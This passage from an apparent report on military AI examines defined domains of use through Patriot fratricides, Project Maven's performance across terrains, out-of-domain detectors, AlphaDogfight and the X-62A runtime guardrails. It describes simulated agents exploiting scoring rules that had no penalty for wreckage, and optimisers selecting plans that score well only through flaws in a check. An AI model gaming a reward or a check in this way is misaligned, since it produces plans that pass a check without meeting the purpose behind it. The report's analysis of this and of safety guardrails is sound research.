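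The board thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. Criteria broad enough for every theatre made the system more dangerous in the one where it was used, although people usually worry that a system's domain is too narrow to cover the place where it is deployed.

The procedures relied on several other things that were missing that night. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. The crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's path changed. Hawley puts the decision time at under ten seconds, but the two figures may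 refer to different intervals. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

The crews' training had much the same limits as the software. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said control officers had trained for 12 years to focus primarily on ballistic missiles. Some of the skills they needed to track other air traffic had atrophied, so they were poorly prepared to notice when the software misjudged an aircraft.

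Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, traced Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting missiles at the edge of space in a nuclear attack. Patriot works lower down, where there is more traffic and more room for mistaken identity. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. They used it in 1991 against Iraqi Scud missiles, because ballistic missile engagements were too fast and complex for direct human control. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army became more confident. On this account, the Army crossed a written limit for a good reason, and success then made the limit seem unimportant.

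### Distribution shift in war

Distribution shift, the difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives in use, takes several forms. The mix of cases may change, as it did when friendly aircraft outnumbered missiles by thousands to one. The cases may look different, as when a program trained on desert images is given images of trucks in snow. The same input may also mean something different. The people who wrote Patriot's criteria took a descending track that gave no reply to be a missile, but on 22 March 2003 it was a Tornado with faulty equipment.

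Let *w*(*c*) be the share of cases that occur in condition *c*, and let *e*(*c*) be the system's failure rate in that condition. The overall failure rate is:

*R* = Σ *w*(*c*) *e*(*c*)

Testers can reweight their results if the shares change, but not if a new condition appears, because they have no value of *e*(*c*) for it.

Self-driving cars have this problem too, since they may meet unfamiliar signs or weather, but those conditions don't become more common because a car handles them badly. In war, an enemy who finds a condition the system handles badly has a reason to create more of it. The vehicle finder in the last section failed on only half a per cent of images overall, but it missed every painted truck seen from high up under a low sun. If the enemy learned of this weakness, painted its trucks and moved them mostly in the early morning, such images might become half of the total, and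 the failure rate would rise to 50 per cent.

Every condition in this example can be inside the written domain. The enemy has changed only the shares of the conditions, and an enemy who could control them completely would push *R* up to the highest *e*(*c*) of any condition. Real enemies have less control, because they have to discover the weakness, they can't choose the weather, and moving only in the early morning slows them down. Still, the average failure rate from a random test gives much weaker assurance against an opponent than against nature.

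Training data is also scarce in a new theatre, because a force can't easily collect thousands of labelled images of an enemy's equipment on the enemy's ground before a war starts. In *A Systems Approach to Achieving the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence in UK Defence*, Pearson, Jolley and Evans (2018) listed two open research questions: how AI can work in new settings with very little training data, and how it can work against an opponent who is trying to deceive it, perhaps with AI of its own. They also asked whether a force should buy a versatile capability for many kinds of conflict or a narrow one for a specific operation and adversary. Both approaches carry risks, as the Tornado case shows for broad criteria and Project Maven's record shows for training on a narrow range of places.

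### Project Maven away from the desert

In C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), a Project Maven official said that an algorithm tailored to one part of the world would not be perfect for another, and that different regions would have different algorithms. In this report's terms, each algorithm would have its own geographic domain.

Maven's early results varied widely. *Operationalizing Project Maven*, in Trajectory Magazine, reports an accuracy of about 80 per cent on people, vehicles and building types after a week of combat trials in the Middle East. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. The special operators there at first found the software useless and disconnected it. Later it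 helped them, and during one raid an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

Subtracting one of these figures from the other would be a mistake. The share of detections that are false alarms doesn't count the objects the program missed, while an accuracy figure may count both kinds of error. The share of false alarms also depends on how many real objects are in view, so it rises over empty country even if the program hasn't changed.

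*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports something closer to a like-for-like comparison. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan fell to 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of images. A drop from seven successes in ten images to three in ten could easily be chance, but chance would be a very poor explanation for the same percentage drop with 100 images in each place.

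Even a reliably measured drop of 40 points might not be due entirely to distribution shift, because people in jungle may be harder for anyone to see. To separate the two causes, testers would need to score human analysts, or a model trained on jungle, on the same Philippine images. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, compares Maven with human analysts, but not on jungle images. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. The same summary attributes Maven's lower success outside deserts to training data that emphasised deserts.

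When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's AI was not adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, an interview with Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Manson, 2026). American staff gathered more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the algorithms also performed poorly on tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Such tanks are bound to be scarce in images collected in peacetime, because fighting produces them.

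By May 2022, after the early difficulties, the 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing possible targets to the Ukrainians. Kraus reports 70 targets on some days and 267 on the busiest. These numbers indicate heavy use of the retrained system but don't measure how often it was right.

Fast retraining takes a lot of labour. *Point, click, destroy* says that a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images. At a minute per image, labelling them would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. The retrained algorithm then needs new tests with images from different days, which can't be collected in a single night.

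The time a system spends outside its tested conditions also depends on how quickly the enemy changes. Suppose an enemy significantly changes its jamming, decoys or drones every 30 days, and a force takes ten days to notice the change, retrain the system and retest it. The system then spends a third of its time outside its tested conditions. If the enemy makes such a change every ten days, each update is obsolete by the time it arrives.

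Ukraine has tried to shorten the delay by testing at the front. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, describes "Test in Ukraine", a programme in which foreign firms try out their products in combat and get feedback almost at once. Brave1, a defence technology accelerator backed by the Ukrainian government, runs the programme. Brave1's head says firms don't have to wait months for permits. Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, objects that Ukrainian soldiers and civilians suffer when the products fail. He also points out that combat feedback is hard to interpret because the people involved often don't know what was on the ground, so a strike on a decoy may look like a success for some time.

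### What an automatic warning can detect

A force can react sooner if the system warns that conditions have changed. Out-of-domain detection scores how unfamiliar each input seems and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score might be the input's distance from the training examples, as measured inside the model, or the amount of disagreement between several models trained on the same data. Some detectors treat low confidence as a warning. That is risky, because a classifier that must choose among twenty vehicle types can label a vehicle of some other type with high confidence.

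Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but also flags more ordinary ones. Let *D* be the share of out-of-domain inputs that the detector flags and *F* the share of in-domain inputs that it flags by mistake. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of input *x* inside the domain and *q*(*x*) its probability outside, then every detector that looks only at *x* obeys this limit:

*D* − *F* ≤ ½ Σ | *q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*) |

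The right-hand side is 1 when the two sets of inputs do not overlap and 0 when they are identical. The best possible detector reaches this limit by flagging exactly those inputs that are more likely to occur outside the domain than inside it. If a truck under a net produces the same pixels as an empty field, only another source of information, such as radar, can help. A detector can catch 95 per cent of out-of-domain inputs while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of ordinary ones only if the right-hand side is at least 0.9.

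Training the detector is also difficult, because developers have examples from inside the domain but often none from outside it. To keep *F* at 5 per cent, they must set the detector to raise no alarm over a range of inputs that contains 95 per cent of the ordinary ones. A shift whose inputs fall in that range will go undetected, and an enemy who can experiment with the system may find such a shift. So no detector can be guaranteed to catch every possible shift. Developers can do much better if they can predict which changes are likely. If they have pictures of snow, smoke and night, for example, they can train an ordinary classifier to recognise those conditions.

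The measured performance of a detector for out-of-domain inputs depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the testers chose. Researchers often report the probability that the detector will score a random out-of-domain input higher than a random in-domain one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector for a daylight camera might come close to 1 on infrared images but barely exceed 0.5 on images of a new truck that resembles one in the domain. A buyer who sees only one number should ask which unfamiliar inputs the testers used.

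Even a good detector gives many false alarms if conditions rarely leave the domain. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of out-of-domain images, wrongly flags 5 per cent of normal ones, and 2 per cent of images are out of domain. Among 10,000 images:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of domain | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| In domain | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

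Only 190 of the 680 alarms are right, or about 28 per cent. Analysts may start to ignore the alarms if seven in ten are false. For nine in ten to be right, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5 per cent to about 0.2 per cent without catching fewer of the real cases. If 20 per cent of the images were out of domain, about 83 per cent of the original detector's alarms would be right. Its alarms are therefore more trustworthy in a new theatre, where more images are out of domain, than at home.

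The detector is useful even though only 28 per cent of the images it flags are out of domain, because it misses very few that are. Only 10 of the 9,320 unflagged images are out of domain, or about 0.1 per cent, compared with 2 per cent of all images. If the program fails on at most 1 per cent of images inside the domain, then by the last section's worst-case calculation its overall failure rate could be as high as 3 per cent without the detector. If the analysts take over all the flagged images, the failure rate on the rest is at most about 1.2 per cent, but they have to look at 680 images in every 10,000 themselves.

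Looking at many inputs together also helps to detect a shift. Suppose a detector flags 5 per cent of images before a shift and 20 per cent after it. A single flag is weak evidence, but a rule that gives a warning when at least 12 of 100 images are flagged would catch the shift almost 99 per cent of the time and give a false warning less than 0.5 per cent of the time. The images must be independent, and collecting them takes time.

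Neither kind of warning would necessarily have saved the Tornado. Its track met all of Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, so a check of that track alone might have found nothing unusual. The amount of friendly traffic around it was abnormal, and planners could have learned that from the flight schedule without any detector.

### Fallbacks under fire

A warning is useful only if there is something safer to do next. A self-driving car can stop, and the vehicle finder can leave the analyst with plain video, but an air-defence battery that stops firing leaves the people it protects exposed.

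Holding fire isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose a doubtful track has probability *h* of being a missile that would kill 20 people, and is otherwise a friendly aircraft with a crew of two. Firing causes 2(1 − *h*) deaths on average, and holding fire causes 20*h*. Firing therefore causes fewer deaths whenever *h* is above about 9 per cent, even if most such tracks are friendly. The numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the law, the value of waiting for a better look, and what happens when pilots stop trusting their own side's defences. But the better fallback depends on the mix of traffic, because *h* may be far above 9 per cent in a heavy raid and far below it among thousands of friendly flights.

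The Army tried a fallback after a Patriot shot down the Tornado. According to Hawley's 2017 account, Patriot units put their launchers on standby, so the system stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target. Then the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired and destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley says the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

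In both accounts of this second shootdown, the crews believed they were firing at a missile, but the accounts differ on why. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. Hawley says there was no missile and that electromagnetic interference created a false track. In his account, the interceptor flew towards that track, searched with its own seeker and found the aircraft. If he is right, tighter criteria for telling aircraft from missiles might not have prevented the loss, and the tests needed to include interference.

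After the second loss, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence. The batteries then needed specific permission for each engagement, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get it. In Hawley's view, the decision "took Patriot out of the fight". The gap in protection did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for the batteries to stop, but the Air Force could not have relied on that.

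Jamming can remove a fallback. When a drone's software can't identify an object with confidence, it can refer the decision to an operator, but only while its radio link works. Manson says that American planners are concerned about jamming in a war over Taiwan, where drones can't be controlled through a cable trailed across the sea from a ship, and are trying to develop drones that find and attack targets by themselves. Such a drone would lose its human fallback in the conditions it was designed for. According to Bateman and Manson, automatic target recognition has not been successful on these drones. Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer, but late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting the software to many kinds of drone also held the work back, so changed conditions were only part of the problem.

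A force can sometimes bring conditions back inside the domain instead of switching a system off. The Defense Science Board recommended fixing the encrypted identification system and giving returning aircraft safe corridors, which would make friendly aircraft easier to recognise. After the Tornado inquiry, the commander of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft test its identification equipment with a controller after take-off. The Tornado's crew had procedures for flying with failed equipment, but could use them only if they knew it had failed.

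### Planning around a known limit

A fixed domain can still be useful in war because commanders already work with equipment that has limits. They don't expect a shallow-water boat to cross an ocean, and if they know that a recognition program succeeds 70 per cent of the time over dusty ground and 30 per cent over jungle, they can have human analysts cover the jungle. A written domain shows them limits they would otherwise learn from accidents, so they can decide where to put people, spare sensors and extra caution.

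Manson reports that planners for the Pacific argue that once a war has begun and civilian ships have had time to leave, everything in a certain box of sea is essentially hostile. An algorithm that can detect ships but not identify them might then be good enough, though the planners would not accept it in a city. The box is a domain of use limited in place and time, and its safety depends on the assumption that civilians have gone and friendly vessels stay out. The algorithm can't check that assumption because it can't tell one ship from another, so someone has to monitor the box by other means.

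The Patriot case supports the reply only in part, because people did know about several of the limits. Encrypted identification had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board's task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. But Hawley found in 2007 that this information did not reach the crews' training or procedures, and that the Army assumed, without testing the assumption, that operators would make up for the errors. The British inquiry added that the Tornado might have flown a different route if the route planners had considered where the Patriot batteries were. A commander can plan around a limit only if somebody tells the people who plan the routes and write the training and the rules for firing.

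Repairs can also be slow. The Army revised Patriot's software to fix many of the problems from Iraq and tested the new version with a unit of soldiers. Hawley, whose team took part in the evaluation, reported in 2007 that mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft, lost tracks and broken network links were still far too frequent during the test. This was partly because the soldiers had not learned to use the new version well enough, so the test could not show clearly how much the software had improved.

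Nobody can plan around a limit that is missing from the written domain, such as the interference that may have produced the false missile track. For such cases, the Defense Science Board, in a passage that Hawley quotes, proposed training crews on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises", so that they would have some experience of noticing the system was wrong when nobody had told them how it would fail.

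## Can a domain be fixed when the aim is a solution no human has found?

Nobody wanted the surprises that Patriot crews met in 2003. But armed forces also hope for welcome surprises, in which a system proposes a plan that neither their own staff nor the enemy had thought of. This hope leads to an argument against requiring a domain of use:

1. Developers must state a system's domain before anyone fields the system.
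2. AI is most valuable on problems that people have not met or have not solved.
3. Nobody can state in advance what nobody has met.
4. The requirement therefore either excludes the most valuable uses or lets developers get by with empty wording, such as "supports commanders in complex and unforeseen situations".

The argument has a gap because premise 2 covers both problems nobody has met and problems nobody has solved, but premise 3 covers only problems nobody has met. People can often describe an unsolved problem completely. For example, a transport officer can write down every stop and fuel limit of a delivery run without knowing the best order for the stops.

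Premise 1 is true but too weak to support the argument. A domain lists tasks, conditions and purposes, not the solutions a system will find. The table for the imaginary vehicle finder limits altitude, light and terrain without specifying where the trucks are. Nor does anyone have to write a domain years ahead. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, advise commanders to consider the time, place and context of each deployment of a decision support system, and to adjust or end it when conditions change. A staff could write a domain a week before an operation and still fix it before use, though that would leave only a week for testing.

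Premise 2 is exaggerated. Much of the demand for military AI comes from familiar work, because there is more of it than people can finish. According to an article from Stanford's Hoover Institution, the Pentagon started Project Maven to help analysts sift imagery from thousands of sensors. Probasco and colleagues list other uses that officials and companies have proposed, including predicting when equipment will need maintenance, mapping supply chains and matching weapons to targets. Officers did all of this before AI, but more slowly. A single original plan that shortened a war could still be worth more than years of faster image sorting, but that is a hope about particular systems, not a general fact about AI.

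Premise 3 is ambiguous, because "what nobody has met" can mean a single case or a whole kind of case. A rule can cover single cases that nobody has met. For example, a Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ possible arrangements, a number with 173 digits. Almost none of them has ever appeared in a game, yet a short rulebook determines which moves are legal and who has won. Premise 3 is true only of kinds of case that nobody can yet describe, such as a weapon nobody has invented or a use nobody has thought of for the system.

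### Three kinds of novelty

A problem can be new because its solution, the situation or the task is new, and each kind of newness has different consequences for a written domain.

| What is new | Example | What people can write beforehand | What they can't know beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution | A faster supply route through known roads | The task, the conditions and the test of success | How the program will succeed |
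| The situation | Finding trucks under a new kind of camouflage | The task, the test of success and the conditions known so far | Whether the program works in the new conditions |
| The task | Using pictures of trucks to judge whether enemy troops are about to mutiny | Nothing specific to the task, until someone thinks of it | What would count as a right answer |

A new solution causes no trouble for the written domain, since the conditions stay the same and only the output is unexpected.

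The last section dealt with the problem of new situations. Probasco and colleagues give a civilian example from 2020, when models that had predicted shopping, traffic and supply chains well began to fail because the pandemic had changed people's habits. The models' tasks had not changed. A written domain can show users that the evidence for such a model came from ordinary years, but it can't make the model work.

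The argument against the requirement is strongest when the task is new, because testers need a standard of success and nobody has written one. But somebody still has to assign the task before the system can begin. That person could write down what the system is to do and what would count as success, which leaves the difficulty of finding time to test.

In real problems, the situation and the solution are often both new, as when an enemy fields an unfamiliar weapon and a staff asks a program for an original defence against it. The domain then has to describe the weapon well enough for someone to tell whether a proposed defence would stop it.

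### AlphaGo's move 37

In 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because expert players had not expected it. The Hoover Institution article describes the "Move 37 effect" as "catnip for military leaders". It calls the effect the "ultimate prize" for a military decision support system because the enemy would not anticipate such a move and would find it hard to counter.

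AlphaGo's domain can be defined briefly as a 19-by-19 board, the rules of Go, two players and a time limit. The players count points to decide who has won. Developers could test the program by playing many games and counting its wins, without judging individual moves. A tester who required every move to look sensible to an expert might have rejected move 37. That move was a new solution to a known task, which is evidence that a fixed domain leaves room for originality.

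A Go-playing program is a useful model for war only where the military problem resembles Go. In Go, both players see the whole board, neither can introduce a new kind of stone, and a program can play as many practice games as its owners can pay for. In a military campaign, the enemy hides its forces and changes its equipment, practice wars are impossible, and the two governments may disagree for years about who won.

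Surprise also matters for a different reason in war than in Go. Lee could see move 37 and think about it before he replied, so the move had to be good even against an opponent who was looking at it. Many military plans work only while the enemy fails to understand them, so a highly original plan can still collapse when an enemy scout reports what is happening. Being hard to anticipate is an advantage, but AlphaGo's move demonstrated a different one.

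The Hoover article is less hopeful elsewhere, warning that war often produces inputs far from a model's training data and that keeping a system within narrow contexts can make it "more a hindrance than an asset". So the article values originality but treats narrowness as an obstacle, although AlphaGo found its original move within a very narrow domain.

Other researchers have hoped for original tactics in air combat. *Autonomous Agent for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (2023) describes plans for an agent that would learn to fight aircraft too distant for a pilot to see. The agent was expected to develop new tactics through self-play, training against versions of itself in a simulator, where engineers can fix the rules as firmly as in Go.

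### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The best public record of what happens to such tactics outside a simulator comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. Its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme used dogfights, close fights between aircraft within sight of each other, to build trust in combat autonomy. The AlphaDogfight Trials came first, and their purpose was to explore whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). Eight teams competed, and the final took place on 20 August 2020 at Johns Hopkins APL, an applied physics laboratory in Maryland.

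A team from Lockheed Martin came second. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021) set out the rules. Each agent flew a simulated F-16 fighter against another and could adjust its throttle and control surfaces 50 times a second. It damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was 500 to 3,000 feet away and inside a narrow cone in front of the agent's nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was:

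*D* = (3000 − *d*) / 2500

A gun attack from 500 feet did twice as much damage per second as one from 1,750 feet, and an attack from 3,000 feet did none. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet. If neither aircraft had lost after 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

The team used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a computer adjusts it to favour those that earn a higher reward. They trained one agent to seek a good position, one to make cautious gun attacks and one to make aggressive gun attacks, then trained a selector to switch between them. None of the three was always best, because the results depended on the starting positions and the opponent.

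Because the rules stayed fixed, the engineers could compare 13 versions of the whole agent over the same set of fights without having to decide beforehand which manoeuvres should win. The version they entered fought 100 times against each of three computer opponents, winning 191 fights, losing 57 and drawing 52.

Heron Systems, a small defence company, won the competition. According to the Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, its agent turned straight towards each opponent, fired as it approached and swerved away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. It shot down other computer pilots 213 times and lost 16 times. The agent then fought an experienced F-16 pilot, call sign "Banger", who had watched the earlier fights and tried to evade its attacks. He survived longer than most of the computer pilots but lost all five rounds without firing a shot.

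Human pilots in training may not normally fly within 500 feet of each other or attack head-on. The Center for Public Integrity explains that the rule prevents accidents, and that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the wreckage, which can ruin the engine.

The agent's tactic of shooting face-on was not new, since instructors already forbid human pilots to use it. The agent's achievement was to make it succeed repeatedly. The Center for Public Integrity called the tactic "a game plan unimaginable for human pilots". The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which also entered a team, more modestly called it a difficult manoeuvre that fighter pilots don't typically use.

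The simulator helped the Heron agent in two ways. First, every agent received the opponent's exact position, velocity and attitude, without sensor noise. According to Aviation Today (2020), an Air Force weapons school graduate who co-hosted the event called the agent's aim "superhuman" but added that such perfect information never occurs in an actual theatre of war. Second, the rules Pope and colleagues describe include no penalty for near misses or flying through wreckage. Their own agent also made aggressive head-on attacks and beat a human pilot 5–0. Since two separately built agents came to rely on such attacks, the scoring rules are a likely cause.

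The 5–0 score is also weaker evidence than it sounds. For five wins in five rounds, the method used earlier for 300 clean trials gives a 95 per cent upper bound of about 45 per cent on the agent's chance of not winning a round. That bound assumes the rounds were independent, but all five were against the same man in a virtual-reality headset. GTRI pointed out that fighter pilots don't typically train in virtual reality, so the result might have been different in a familiar setting.

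Whether the head-on attack is a good tactic depends on what a force wants to protect. It is a poor tactic if a pilot destroys the enemy and then dies in the wreckage, but a force with cheap uncrewed aircraft might accept losing one that way. The Center for Public Integrity quotes the writer Peter Singer on sacrificing AI-piloted aircraft to shield human pilots. A more realistic simulator could show how often wreckage destroys the attacker, but an officer would still have to decide how much losing the aircraft matters. The system's written purpose should state that decision, and the agent's reward should reflect it.

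### The X-62A flights

DARPA then put AI agents in a real aircraft. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is an F-16 modified so that its computers can imitate other aircraft or let an AI agent fly it. Agents first flew it in late 2022, with safety pilots on board who could take control. DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights used varied starting conditions, simulated opponents and simulated weapons. The team had no major problems but found some expected differences from the simulator's results.

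Live flight also required limits that the simulations lacked. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but without rules on how "not to break the airplane" by overloading its structure. Engineers added these rules before the live flights. The Washington Times (2024) likewise noted that the agent that won 5–0 in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe. Because such rules could prohibit maneuvers that had won in simulation, the earlier results were weak evidence about the agents that actually flew.

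In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these flights the first in-air tests of AI against a human pilot in a dogfight. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to offensive ones and finally to nose-to-nose engagements. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that in the nose-to-nose engagements the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Heron's agent had sometimes come within a twentieth of that distance of its simulated opponents, so these flights did not test its closest passes.

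Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The programme manager told reporters that the pilots had not needed to take control in the 21 earlier flights either, but he would not say who won the dogfights because the results were classified. The public record is therefore evidence that the agents flew safely within their limits, but it does not show whether their tactics worked.

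The early test flights are only indirect evidence about the safety of the software that flew at the end. Kohler says the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. If the same software had flown each time, 21 flights without a takeover would give an upper bound of about 13 per cent on the chance of a takeover per flight. The changes probably made the aircraft safer, and making them quickly was one purpose of the programme.

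Later work on the X-62A shows how engineers can limit an aircraft's behaviour without predicting its manoeuvres. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a runtime constraint, which is a rule that separate software enforces while a system operates. Their software has a model of how the aircraft moves, a limit such as a minimum altitude, and a backup manoeuvre such as returning to level flight. It keeps calculating what would happen if the backup manoeuvre began now:

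margin(*x*) = min { *h*_b(φ(*T*, *x*)), min *h*(φ(θ, *x*)) for θ from 0 to *T* }

Here *x* is the aircraft's present state and φ(θ, *x*) is its state after θ seconds of the backup manoeuvre, which lasts up to *T* seconds. The function *h* measures the distance from the limit, and *h*_b measures how safely the aircraft has returned to a condition it can maintain. Suppose an aircraft is diving through 3,000 feet and must stay above 1,000. If pulling out now would take it down to 1,400 feet before it levelled off safely, the margin for altitude is 400 feet. As the margin shrinks, the software mixes more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's commands, until the manoeuvre replaces them completely.

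Singletary and colleagues tested the software in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, location and acceleration forces. It enforced every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break one. The tests used a human pilot, although the method is also meant for AI agents. Its mathematical guarantee depends on its model of the aircraft, and the software enforces only the limits it has been given. It could keep an aircraft above 1,000 feet during a new tactic, but it would not keep the aircraft away from wreckage unless engineers added a rule and a way to detect the wreckage.

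Dogfights in the X-62A are still far from war. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft's AI work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments, uncooperative adversaries or missions other than air-to-air combat. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying a standard F-16, one of a group that engineers had converted for such tests. A pilot on board could switch between human and AI control. The next programme will test agents in fights beyond visual range and with several aircraft. DARPA's programme manager said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of modern war.

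### Finding an answer and checking it

In the simulator, engineers could see from the score which tactics had won. For some other military problems, people can check a new answer directly, regardless of how a program found it. A supply truck with 12 stops can visit them in 12 × 11 × 10 × … × 1 = 479,001,600 different orders. A transport officer can check a proposed order by adding up the fuel and time for its 12 legs, starting from the depot, and comparing the totals with the limits. A computer that tries a million orders a second needs eight minutes to try them all. With 20 stops, it would need about 77,000 years, but the officer could still check a proposed order by adding up 20 legs.

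For problems like this, the officer needs much less evidence about the program that finds the route. Even if the program is badly tested or is working on a map unlike any in its training data, a bad route would fail the check before a truck left the depot. The officer does need evidence about the check. The check's domain might require a road map less than a day old and fuel figures that hold for loaded trucks in winter. If a bridge has collapsed since the map was drawn, a route that crosses it will still pass the check.

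This check shows that a route is possible, but not that it is the best. Adding up its 12 legs can't confirm a claim by the program's makers that no shorter route exists. The officer can also add up the staff's own route and see which is shorter, which is usually enough to choose between them. But the comparison covers only what the officer measured, and the shorter route may pass through a village where an ambush is likely.

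A powerful search makes any flaw in a check more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 gets the top score only because of a flaw in the scoring. A staff that considers five plans has about a 0.05 per cent chance of including such a plan. A program that searches a million will find about 100, and it will pick one of them because they have the highest scores. Something similar may have happened in AlphaDogfight, where agents searched for whatever the scoring rules favoured and the rules did not account for wreckage. So a check that has worked well for human plans may need strengthening before a force relies on it for a program's plans.

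A deception plan is much harder to check. Suppose a program proposes to make the enemy command expect a landing in the north when the real one will be in the south. The staff can check that there are enough ships, that the timetable is possible and that the plan is lawful, but not whether the enemy commander will be deceived, because that depends on what the commander already knows and suspects. The only real test is to carry out the plan, and an enemy who has been deceived once will be more careful the next time. Even success would be hard to interpret, since the commander might have kept troops in the north for another reason. This is a case of the missing ground truth that the Defense Innovation Board conceded in 2019.

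Yet the staff could write a domain for the deception planner by naming the theatre, the opponent, the forces available and the purpose. But they couldn't test the planner within that domain. The argument at the start of this section is therefore partly wrong about where the difficulty lies. When the task is known and only the solution is new, the domain is often easy to state, and if the requirement fails, it fails at the testing stage.

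Probasco and colleagues distinguish predictions based on physics from predictions about people. Weather follows physical laws and forecasters have enormous amounts of data, but forecasts are reliable only about a week ahead. Human decisions are more complex, and observers can't see the thoughts behind them. The paper cites a review which found that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics. Simulated practice could teach an agent to fly because engineers can check simulations of missiles and aircraft against real ones, but they can't check a simulation of an enemy general's suspicions that way.

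Some of this uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. As Probasco and colleagues explain, someone who tosses a fair coin often enough can become very sure that the chance of heads is 50 per cent, but will be no better at predicting the next toss. An enemy can make some choices equally unpredictable by tossing a coin.

War games provide a partial check. A staff can play a strange plan against officers who act as the enemy and see whether it works. Suppose that one strange plan in 20 is better than the staff's own, and that the war game passes 80 per cent of the better plans and 10 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 strange plans, 40 better ones and 95 others would pass, so about 30 per cent of those that passed would be improvements. That is six times the share before the war game, so the game is worth playing, but most of the plans that passed would still be worse than the staff's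 own. These figures are invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real ones, because that would require trying the plans on the enemy.

Developers can also change an output so that part of it can be checked. Probasco and colleagues compare two displays. One shows a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. The other shows that unrest followed within a stated number of weeks in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs. An analyst can verify the second figure from records, see whether it rests on ten cases or a thousand, and judge whether the present case is similar. For a deception plan, the equivalent might be a list of past deceptions with the same features, though an entirely original plan would have a short list or none.

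### When the enemy changes the problem

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argue in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* that machines may be able to replace human decision-makers where the problem is well defined and there is plenty of relevant data. They think these conditions are rare in war, because military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data are sparse. They therefore expect AI to increase the need for people to decide which data to collect, which predictions to make and which decisions to take. Writing a domain of use involves this kind of judgment, so on their view it should become more important as forces use more AI.

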